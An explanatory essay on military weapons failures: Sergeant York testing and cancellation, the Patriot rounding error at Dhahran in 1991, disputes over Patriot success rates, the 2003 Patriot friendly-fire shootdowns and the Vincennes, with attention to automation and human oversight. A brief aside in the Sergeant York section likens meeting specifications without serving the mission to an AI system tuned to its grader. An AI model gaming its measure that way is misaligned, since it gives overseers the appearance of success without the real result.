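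### Under repair two-thirds of the time

The evaluators disagreed much less about suitability. The Army required the gun to be available for operations 90 percent of the time, but its own test agency measured 64 percent at best, excluding supply and administrative delays. With those delays included, the agency estimated 33 percent, so a unit with twelve guns could expect to have about four ready at any time.

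Repairs took an average of two hours, when the limit was half an hour for the gun's own unit and one hour for the next level of support. If repairs accounted for all the downtime in the 64 percent figure, crews were getting only about 3.6 hours of use between them:

3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 2.0) ≈ 64 percent

This looks much worse than the 21 hours between failures in the developmental test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 21-hour figure counts only failures that affect a mission, and a gun may also need repair for smaller faults. But availability is more useful to a commander who needs guns on a particular morning.

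### Helicopters at six kilometers

The Army complained mainly that the test judged a gun with a range of 4 kilometers against helicopters hovering up to 6 kilometers away. Stars and Stripes (1985) traced the longer distance to intelligence reports from the war in Afghanistan of a Soviet helicopter that could fire guided missiles from that far. Under Secretary of the Army James Ambrose said the Army had argued that the threat was largely theoretical because Soviet pilots would not hit much at 6 kilometers in a real battle, especially among Europe's hills and under its frequent clouds. Pentagon officials overruled the Army, and in the test the distant helicopters demolished the force.

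Ambrose had a point, since Ford could not have fixed the gun's shorter range with better software or more reliable parts. But his argument was about blame, and if the officials were right about the threat, the tanks would have been just as exposed in a war whoever was at fault. The mismatch also predated the reports from Afghanistan, since the Soviet helicopter missile of 1977 already outranged the gun by a kilometer.

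Officials who knew the test results told the newspaper that the software also could never distinguish low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from trees, rocks and hills.

The range problem explains how a weapon can do well against its specifications and badly in its mission. The gun could have met all 163 specifications and still left the tanks open to attack from 6 kilometers. Ford had good reason to concentrate on the specifications, because they were the contract's measure of its work (an AI system tuned to its grader raises a similar problem). Congress also relied on them and, according to Time, would release more money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met or exceeded them.

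### The cancellation and the warranty

On August 22, 1985, the Army briefed Weinberger and recommended that he finish the third year's production. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986), the Army reasoned that suppliers had already made so many parts that another $200 million would bring the total to 263 guns, and that cancelling might cost about as much.

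Weinberger cancelled the program on August 27. He said the gun offered only "marginal improvements" (quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe*) over existing weapons and that stopping would save $3 billion. He still considered it better than any existing gun for defending troops against Soviet helicopters, so he could reject the Army's advice without disputing its comparison with the Vulcan.

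The two sides were also pricing different purchases. Weinberger's $3 billion was roughly the cost of completing the program of more than 600 guns, while the Army proposed to stop at 263. The smaller purchase looks cheap only if the guns were worth operating. At 33 percent availability, about 87 of the 263 would have been ready at any time, but the Army would have had to pay for crews, training and spare parts for all 263.

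The cancellation left the warranty largely unused. The developmental test that ended in May was the basis for deciding which faults Ford had to correct at no extra charge. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989), General Maloney said Ford "would have taken a bath" if the Army had bought the third batch, partly because of the hardware it would have had to fix. Sources close to the company said Ford had projected a loss of more than $200 million, although another insider called that figure greatly exaggerated.

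The warranty did not cover the results of the mock battles, although GAO expected that fixing the specification failures would probably help somewhat in combat too. Some critics wanted the government to end the contract for default, which would have made Ford liable for the money already spent. Army officials felt Ford had kept to the letter of the contract, and the government instead ended the contract for its own convenience.

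The 1989 settlement put the final cost to taxpayers at $1.445 billion, less than the $1.8 billion Weinberger had announced. GAO says the Army had received 64 finished guns, while newspapers at the time reported 65. By 1989 the Air Force and Navy were using about 25 of them for training, and most of the others were in storage.

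## Use beyond the tested conditions: the Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

Unlike the Sergeant York, the Patriot air defense missile did well enough in its tests to enter service. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile and did not fire at it. The Scud hit a warehouse that the Army was using as a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, and a tiny timekeeping error had grown with every hour.

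### From aircraft to ballistic missiles

The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery has one radar, a control station and several launchers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), crews were supposed to move the battery often to avoid detection and run it for only a few hours in each place. Under that plan, there was little reason to consider how the computer would behave after four days of continuous operation.

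In the 1980s the Army upgraded the Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, describes two early tests. In 1986 a Patriot intercepted a Lance, an American battlefield missile, and in 1987 one intercepted another Patriot that was imitating a ballistic missile. The newest version had a better fuze and warhead, but the Army owned only three when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Army took them from a test range and shipped them to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stenciled on their sides.

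Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly farther, which also made them faster. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony by a GAO official, gives the speed of the Iraqi version, the Al-Hussein, as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second. The Army had intended the upgrade for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, adapted the software to the faster missile in less than a week. By the end of February 1991, the Army had modified the software six times.

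Batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel mostly stayed in one place because they defended airfields, ports and cities that might come under attack at any hour. Crews therefore ran the system for much longer than the designers had planned, with hastily changed software and against a faster target.

### How the range gate works

When the Patriot's radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the radar's next look. To confirm the detection, it processes only the echoes from an area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer keeps tracking it as a Scud. If nothing appears there, the computer dismisses the first detection as a false alarm.

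The prediction depends on a simple formula:

distance traveled = speed × time since the last detection

At 2,000 meters per second, an error of one hundredth of a second puts the gate 20 meters from where it should be.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. But one tenth has no exact binary form. Its digits repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimal:

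0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer stored numbers in 24 bits, which left room for 23 digits after the point, and it dropped the rest. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. Every tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

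GAO calculated how far this would move the gate:

| Time since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.0275 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 seconds | 137 meters |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 seconds | 687 meters |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. The gate shifted that far after about 20 hours, and at Dhahran the shift was five times as large.

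The 687 meters in GAO's table do not match the Scud speed given elsewhere in the same report. At that speed, 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 meters per second), a missile covers only about 575 meters in 0.3433 seconds. That speed fits the Soviet missile. The table implies a speed of about 2,000 meters per second (6,560 feet per second), which is within Davis's range for the Al-Hussein, so GAO probably used the speed of this Iraqi version. Either distance would have put the Scud far outside the gate.

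### Why the error did not cancel

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 article by the computer scientist Skeel, explains a puzzle left by this arithmetic. The range gate depends on the time between two radar detections, not on the time since the computer started. If both readings come from the same slow clock, they are wrong by almost the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error.

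Suppose, for illustration, that the radar detects a Scud exactly 100 hours after the restart and looks again one second later. With the old conversion for both readings, the computer gets

360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds.

The result is short by only a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels about two millimeters.

Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion when they adapted the Patriot to ballistic missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an old, inaccurate reading from a new, accurate one:

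360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The computer would then look for the Scud about 687 meters too far along its path, where the missile would be about a third of a second later. The Patriot would have tracked the missile better if the programmers had kept using the old conversion everywhere.

A programmer who checked the new conversion by itself would have found that it worked. Tests of the whole system could easily have missed the mistake too, because one hour after a restart the gate was off by only 7 meters.

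GAO did not mention the partly applied change, and Skeel did not name the people who told him about it. But GAO's account is incomplete without something like it, because a clock that is slow by one part in a million cannot by itself cause a miss of half a kilometer.

The Army was more cautious than GAO about the cause. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on internal Army documents, investigators thought the software error was the most likely explanation but believed nobody would ever know for sure. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

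### Two weeks in February

Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data gave the Project Office its first evidence of the problem. The dates below come from GAO, except for the shipping dates, which come from *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student seminar paper that cites the 1991 trade press.

- **February 11:** The Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous use.
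- **February 16:** The office released corrected software.
- **February 21:** The office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and told them that a software change was on its way. It did not tell them how long was too long.
- **February 23 and 24:** The tapes left the United States and reached Riyadh, without the highest delivery priority.
- **February 25:** The Scud hit the barracks.
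- **February 26:** The corrected software arrived in Dhahran.

Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight hours or more at a time, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. They also did not use the Israeli data to work out when the Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. The calculation is simple, since a gate that shifts 20 percent in eight hours shifts 50 percent in 20 hours, which is enough for the system to lose track of a Scud.

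The battery at Dhahran had been running for just over four days when the Scud arrived, so it must have started around the time of the February 21 warning. It would have passed the 20-hour limit the next day. A specific instruction could still have reached the crew in time.

The Seattle Times reported that technicians sent no alert, which conflicts with GAO's account of the February 21 message. GAO investigated for longer and described what was in the message, so its version is probably right. The difference mattered little in practice, because crews could not tell from the message that they had to restart the computer. The program office said it had not considered the change significant because it had not seen any related tracking problems. But the American batteries had no recorders, so the office had little chance of seeing such problems.

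According to Saǧlam, another unit had tracked the Scud as it flew toward Dhahran, so the crew was expecting it, but nothing appeared on their screens. The battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, was in an underground bunker, where he watched the missile come within about 20 miles of the air base and could see that the battery's radar was not tracking it. A few minutes later, an Air Force unit phoned to tell him that the missile had landed.

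### What a restart or a longer test would have done

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. A crew that did this every eight hours would have kept the shift below 55 meters and spent less than five minutes a day on restarts. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so they could have taken turns. Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the director of the Army staff, wrote in June 1991 that a restart would have reduced the chance of the error. If the crew had received a clear instruction to restart, the battery would very probably have tracked the Scud, though it might still have failed to destroy the missile.

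A long test before the war might also have exposed the problem, but only with a fast target. Without a target, the fault would have had no visible effect even after four days of running. With an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour, the gate would not have shifted by 137 meters until the system had been running for about 60 hours, three times as long as for a Scud. (This assumes the same gate size for aircraft, for which GAO gives no figure.) The system could therefore have passed a two-day endurance test with aircraft.

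If Skeel is right about the cause, the test would also have had to be run after the programmers added the new conversion. Repeating a test of several days on each of the six wartime versions would have been difficult. A faster method would have been to set the clock forward in a simulator and then simulate an incoming Scud. The Army had a simulator for Patriot software in Huntsville, Alabama, where GAO's investigators later took part in simulated Scud interceptions. But testers would first have had to think of running time as a condition worth testing, and the original plan for using the Patriot gave them no reason to.

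After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long operation caused no other trouble. The test covered one condition that the designers had overlooked. Finding other such conditions in advance is harder, and the same difficulty arises when a machine-learning system receives data unlike its training data.

### The dispute over the Patriot's success rate

During the war, the barracks strike looked like a rare exception. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. After the war, the Army lowered its estimate several times. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, lists an overall success rate of 96 percent in March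 1991, 69 percent in May 1991 and 59 percent in April 1992. The last figure combined 70 percent in Saudi Arabia with 40 percent in Israel.

The Army counted a success if the Patriot destroyed or disabled the Scud's warhead, or if it pushed the Scud off course and the Scud did no significant damage in the defended area. It had high confidence that it had destroyed the warhead in only about 25 percent of engagements. (An engagement means firing one or more Patriots at a Scud, and there were about 44.)

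The early claims relied partly on the Patriot's own computer, which registered a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position. The system would record a kill even if the fuze went off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy a warhead. The Iraqi Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, creating false targets. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992), crews launched at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

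The Army's other main evidence was the damage on the ground. If nobody had reported damage from a warhead, the Army assumed that the Patriot had destroyed that warhead. But Davis testified that some units never looked for damage. One engineer did the survey in Saudi Arabia, and he covered only about a third of the engagements there. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. One photograph in his draft report was supposed to show a disabled warhead but showed a fuel tank.

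*Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a Congressional Research Service study (Hildreth, 1992), found sufficiently credible data for only one of the warhead kills that the Army claimed. Hildreth added that better evidence might still prove the Army right.

GAO reached a similar conclusion about the Army's revised figures. Its *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. In another 16 percent, the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close. The 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though it is sometimes mistaken for the success rate. In the other engagements, the Patriot may have succeeded without leaving proof.

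Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied news videos of the engagements and argued in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992) that the Patriot's success rate was much lower than the Army claimed and possibly zero. A Patriot has to explode within about 5 to 10 meters of a Scud to have a good chance of hitting it with fragments, but in most of the videos it exploded hundreds of meters away.

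He also calculated how unlikely his videos would be if the Army were right. At the time, the Army claimed to have intercepted at least 80 percent of the Scuds over Saudi Arabia, and crews fired about three Patriots at each. If *p* is the chance that one Patriot succeeds, then

1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.8, so *p* ≈ 0.42.

With that chance, the odds against one hit and 25 misses are more than 60,000 to 1, and even for an intercept rate of 40 percent, they are about 17 to 1. These odds assume that the videos are a random sample and that each shot is independent. But Patriots fired at the same Scud shared a radar, a computer and a cloud of debris, so they would often have missed together. The true odds are therefore less extreme, although an 80 percent success rate still looks very unlikely.

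Critics replied that ordinary video was too crude for this purpose. In a letter to a member of Congress, GAO (1992) reported that experts in universities, industry and the Army considered the videos unreliable. A news camera records 30 frames per second, and a Scud can travel about 70 meters between frames, several times the distance between a hit and a miss. A single camera also cannot show depth. GAO passed on these objections without doing a technical review of the videos.

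Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis later published a method that allowed for the slow cameras. They measured how far a Scud moved between two frames, and counted a shot as a clear miss only if it exploded at least three times that distance from the Scud. By this standard, 24 of 32 shots were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what happened next, such as whether there was a flash when the Scud reached the ground. When they included less complete videos, they scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures and no destroyed warheads. The remaining engagement may have been outside the defended area.

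*Response to Science & Global Security Article*, a rebuttal to the physicists' panel, objected that these criteria virtually guaranteed a finding of failure. Four Scuds emerged from a fireball, with no evidence of an explosion on the ground. Postol and Lewis counted all four as failures, including one whose warhead turned out to be a dud. The objection has some merit for these four, but little for the ten Scuds that every recorded shot clearly missed.

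Even with allowances in the Patriot's favor, the video scores conflict with the Army's 59 percent. Postol and Lewis could not rule out that two of the engagements were duplicates, and one of their 28 failures was the Dhahran Scud, which the battery never fired at. Removing these three and the four doubtful cases leaves 21 failures. If the Patriot succeeded in all of the other 23 engagements, its success rate would be 52 percent. But this calculation assumes that the flashes on the ground were exploding warheads. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Army's position, suggested that many came from burning fuel or harmless debris hitting the ground.

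Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical criticisms of the video analysis and found them "largely wanting." They thought the Army should have used the videos, but they did not calculate their own success rate. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, and General Dan Shomron, the military chief of staff, came to a conclusion close to Postol's. They later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

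Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, made a different argument to Congress in the Patriot's defense. He said that dozens of Scuds had come down in inhabited areas without causing catastrophic damage, so something must have stopped the warheads. But the House committee found that some Scuds had broken up and failed to explode properly even when nobody had fired at them. Many of the warheads that the Army claimed to have destroyed had landed in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas.

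The evidence is too poor to give an exact success rate, but it supports a low rate much better than it supports the Army's figure. The Army's official history instead emphasizes that the Patriot helped keep Israel out of the war and the coalition together. Postol agreed that the missile had been a psychological and political success. He said he might have considered a 10 percent success rate pretty good before the war.

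## Automatic classification and human oversight: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. This was the opposite of the failure at Dhahran in 1991, when a Patriot battery did not fire at a real missile. In the first shootdown, the computer classified a British jet as a missile, and in the second it reported a missile that did not exist. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Soldiers could have overruled the computer in both shootdowns, but they had little time or information, and the Army had trained them to trust it.

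### Two ways to fire

The Patriot's radar follows each moving object, and the computer records its path, called a track. The computer classifies the track by comparing the object's flight with stored criteria for different kinds of target. It also sends a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, an exchange called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). If no answer comes, the computer is more likely to classify the object as hostile.

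John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system's mode determines whether it needs an operator's approval to fire. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

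The difference matters most when a crew hesitates. Suppose operators are too busy or unsure to act in one case out of five. In semi-automatic mode, they let one real missile in five through. In automatic mode, the system fires at every real missile but also at one false target in five, even if the crew would have recognized all the false targets with more time.

According to Hawley, a contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of a mistaken shot was acceptable. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle," meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The logic also gave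 operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed with the need to defend against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of that war with great confidence in the system.

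### The Tornado

The first shootdown happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, which was still March 22 in Greenwich Mean Time, so accounts give both dates. Two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the air force's inquiry, describes how the second was shot down.

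A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar signals. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile on their display, heading straight toward them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

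The crew had followed the rules for self-defense. The inquiry board listed eight contributory factors, and only one, the classification criteria, directly concerned the Patriot's software. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew's training also contributed. It had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the Tornado had been a real missile.

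The crew also knew little about the wider battle. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. With a better picture of the surrounding air traffic, they would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF response.

The Tornado probably failed to answer because of a fault on board. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The airmen could not use the procedure for flying home with a broken IFF without knowing about the fault.

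The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as another contributory factor. However, the codes would have helped only if Mode 1 was still working on the Tornado, and a power failure could have disabled both modes.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, according to *Machine Failing*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile in response. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Secretary of Defense, said in the public summary of its Patriot report that the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system." Both accounts can be true, because a pilot who receives a lock-on warning has to work out whose radar it is. Ding quotes a pilot who said the airmen had no idea where the Patriots were and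 that the batteries locked on to them regularly.

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes the lock-on as a mistake by the Patriot system. The board's summary does not explain why the radar was tracking the F-16, so this incident is weaker evidence of a classification fault than the two shootdowns are.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a safeguard. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look at each target.

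About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed this false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Either he did not know they were in automatic mode or he forgot it under pressure.

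The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. As it approached the ballistic missile's predicted position, it switched on its own seeker to find the target. There was no ballistic missile, but a Navy F/A-18 was nearby. The PAC-3 hit the jet and killed its pilot, identified in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White.

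An Army board of inquiry decided there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubted that the launch crew knew they were firing at an aircraft.

The interference may have come from several Patriot radars working close together. *Machine Failing* reports that when the radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. One of its sources is a 2004 paper by Theodore Postol, the MIT critic of the Patriot's 1991 record, who called his explanation "an informed guess." If he was right, a test with a single battery could not have exposed the problem.

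After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to get permission, so the order largely ended the Patriot's role in the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

### Eleven engagements or twelve

Hawley writes that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, while *Machine Failing* counts three friendly fire incidents in 12 engagements. The Defense Science Board's figures probably explain the difference. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the two firings at friendly jets bring the total to 11. Adding the F-16 incident makes 12, though the Patriot did not fire in that incident.

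| What is counted | Friendly fire incidents | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot firings at any target | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Patriot firings plus the attack on the battery | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% |

The first row is the best measure of how often the Patriot fired at the wrong thing. (Hawley calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements," although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.)

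The last row shows why a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened defended areas. If one sortie in a thousand had a broken IFF, a figure chosen only for illustration, 41 friendly flights would have been unable to answer a signal, more than four for every missile. Up to 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, and the board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could cause a shootdown.

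The Patriot did well against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The evidence was better than in 1991 because other sensors had observed the eight successes. The targets were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight.

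### What testers and researchers already knew

A shootdown rate of two in 41,000 sorties would be very hard to detect by flying ordinary traffic past a battery. A test with 300 friendly flights would have about a 1.5 percent chance of producing even one such error:

1 − (1 − 2/41,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.015

The faults tended to occur under particular conditions, which testers could create on purpose. An aircraft with a broken IFF transponder that descended toward a battery was much more likely to look like a missile than one that answered IFF signals and flew past.

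The military had seen both of the main problems in the Tornado case before the war. *Machine Failing*, citing the defense analyst Paul Scharre, says operational tests had shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or added it to the operators' training. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises as well as in the war. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough repair.

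Hawley had also warned the Army about relying on the system's automatic mode. In 1992, while working on another air defense project, he read the research on how people work with automation and became convinced that this reliance was a mistake. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, without success, and made his argument in a paper called *The Human Side of Automation*.

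After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the inquiry later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This account is Hawley's own, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005. He claims only to have predicted what kinds of errors to expect, not when an accident would happen or how many there would be.

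### Why human oversight was weak

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, sent an email asking how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that the Army should not count on crews staying vigilant. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens exhausts people, and they become slower to notice when something does. Patriot crews did a lot of this watching during the war. If only one battery engaged each of the nine ballistic missiles, about 50 of the 60 batteries never fired at one.

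When an alarm comes, the operator has to work out what the computer has been doing, which aircraft are nearby and whether the classification makes sense. An operator who had been controlling the engagement step by step would already know much of this. Automation gives operators less to do most of the time but makes their job harder in an emergency.

Hawley's second explanation is misplaced trust. The Army's position before the war was that crews should trust the system without question. A long period without mistakes can strengthen this trust, even if the system has met only easy cases. Operators then stop making checks that might reveal an error. (Later experiments measure how people respond to advice from AI systems.)

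The third is training. After 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Training concentrated on what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills," and crews qualified for duty by completing them. Hawley argues that this made the crews brittle, much like the software, because they could handle familiar situations but not strange ones. He would have given trainees difficult cases in which the computer was wrong, and kept them in the job long enough to become experts.

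The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but he doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous weapon. Neither wanted to abandon automation. A large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot, so trusting the computer too little can also get people killed.

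By 2017, the Army had increased oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question a classification. But it had not substantially lengthened the training. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

### The Vincennes

An earlier shootdown, by a Navy ship, raises many of the same questions. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger airliner, for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

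According to *Machine Failing*, the ship's Aegis combat system supplied the correct altitude, which showed the airliner climbing. But the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The official investigations blamed mainly human error, and the software had not failed under the narrow definition of software failure.

Ding traces the error to the design of the display. He interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. In the mid-1970s, Jaffe had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to work this out themselves by comparing altitudes from different moments. Jaffe had served on ships with similar systems during the Vietnam War, but his managers rejected the idea. They had some good reasons, including limited space on the display, the risk of overloading operators, and doubts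 about whether the radar could measure the change accurately. They also said that the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who studied the shootdown, found another possible cause. Aegis labels each track with a number. It may have automatically given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending.

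If this is what happened, Jaffe's indicator would not have prevented the mistake, and might have made the crew more confident in it. An alert about the changed number would have been more useful. A third possibility is that the crew misread the airliner's distance from the ship, which was decreasing, as its altitude.

### Three explanations for the accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee (complexity) and one failure leads to the next before anybody can intervene (tight coupling). He called these "normal accidents." Other researchers answer that some organizations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, operate dangerous technology safely for years. These "high-reliability organizations" defer to experienced people and learn from small failures.

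Ding thinks both theories start too late, after the weapon is in service. He blames the usual "waterfall" method of development, in which contractors fix the requirements, write the software and test it in sequence, with little input from users until the end. The table sorts the evidence by the explanation it supports.

| Incident | Complexity and tight coupling | Weak organization | Users heard too late |
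|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Several faults coincided, with a minute to decide | Training to trust the system; missing codes and communications | Missile criteria not suited to Iraq |
| F-16, 2003 | Many aircraft and batteries in the same area | Pilots did not know where the batteries were | Little direct evidence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False track, then an unintended launch | Director did not know or remember the batteries' mode | Automatic mode with few points of human control |
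| Vincennes, 1988 | Four minutes to decide; possible change of track number | Key officer uncomfortable with computers | No indicator for climbing or descending |

Perrow's theory best fits the F/A-18 shootdown. Commanders had added a safeguard, and its interaction with the automatic mode gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. The theory is less helpful in explaining the Tornado shootdown, because operational testers had already found that the Patriot could make that kind of mistake. The theory is also hard to test, since a complex system with a good record may not have had its accident yet.

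The organizational explanation is stronger for the Tornado than Ding allows. He argues that even experienced operators could have done little, given the IFF problems and the short time they had. But the British board thought that the computer would probably have corrected itself if the crew had waited, and that a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped them. Those are matters of training and communications, which the Army could have improved without redesigning the Patriot.

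Ding's best case is the Vincennes. An engineer with combat experience asked for a particular feature years before the accident, but he and the Navy's operators had little influence on development. The Navy also tested Aegis at sea under predictable conditions, so the tests were unlikely to reveal how crews would cope with surprises.

The Patriot's history fits his theory less well. Before the Army fielded the system, Hawley was already studying how people would use it, and his early work supported the case against using the automatic mode on aircraft. The Army's first guidance took the same position, but the Army abandoned it after the 1991 war. In this respect, the problem was that the Army stopped following good advice, not that the advice came too late. Some people in the Army had also favored the automatic mode from the beginning, so earlier consultation could have produced more automation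 if the developers had listened to them.

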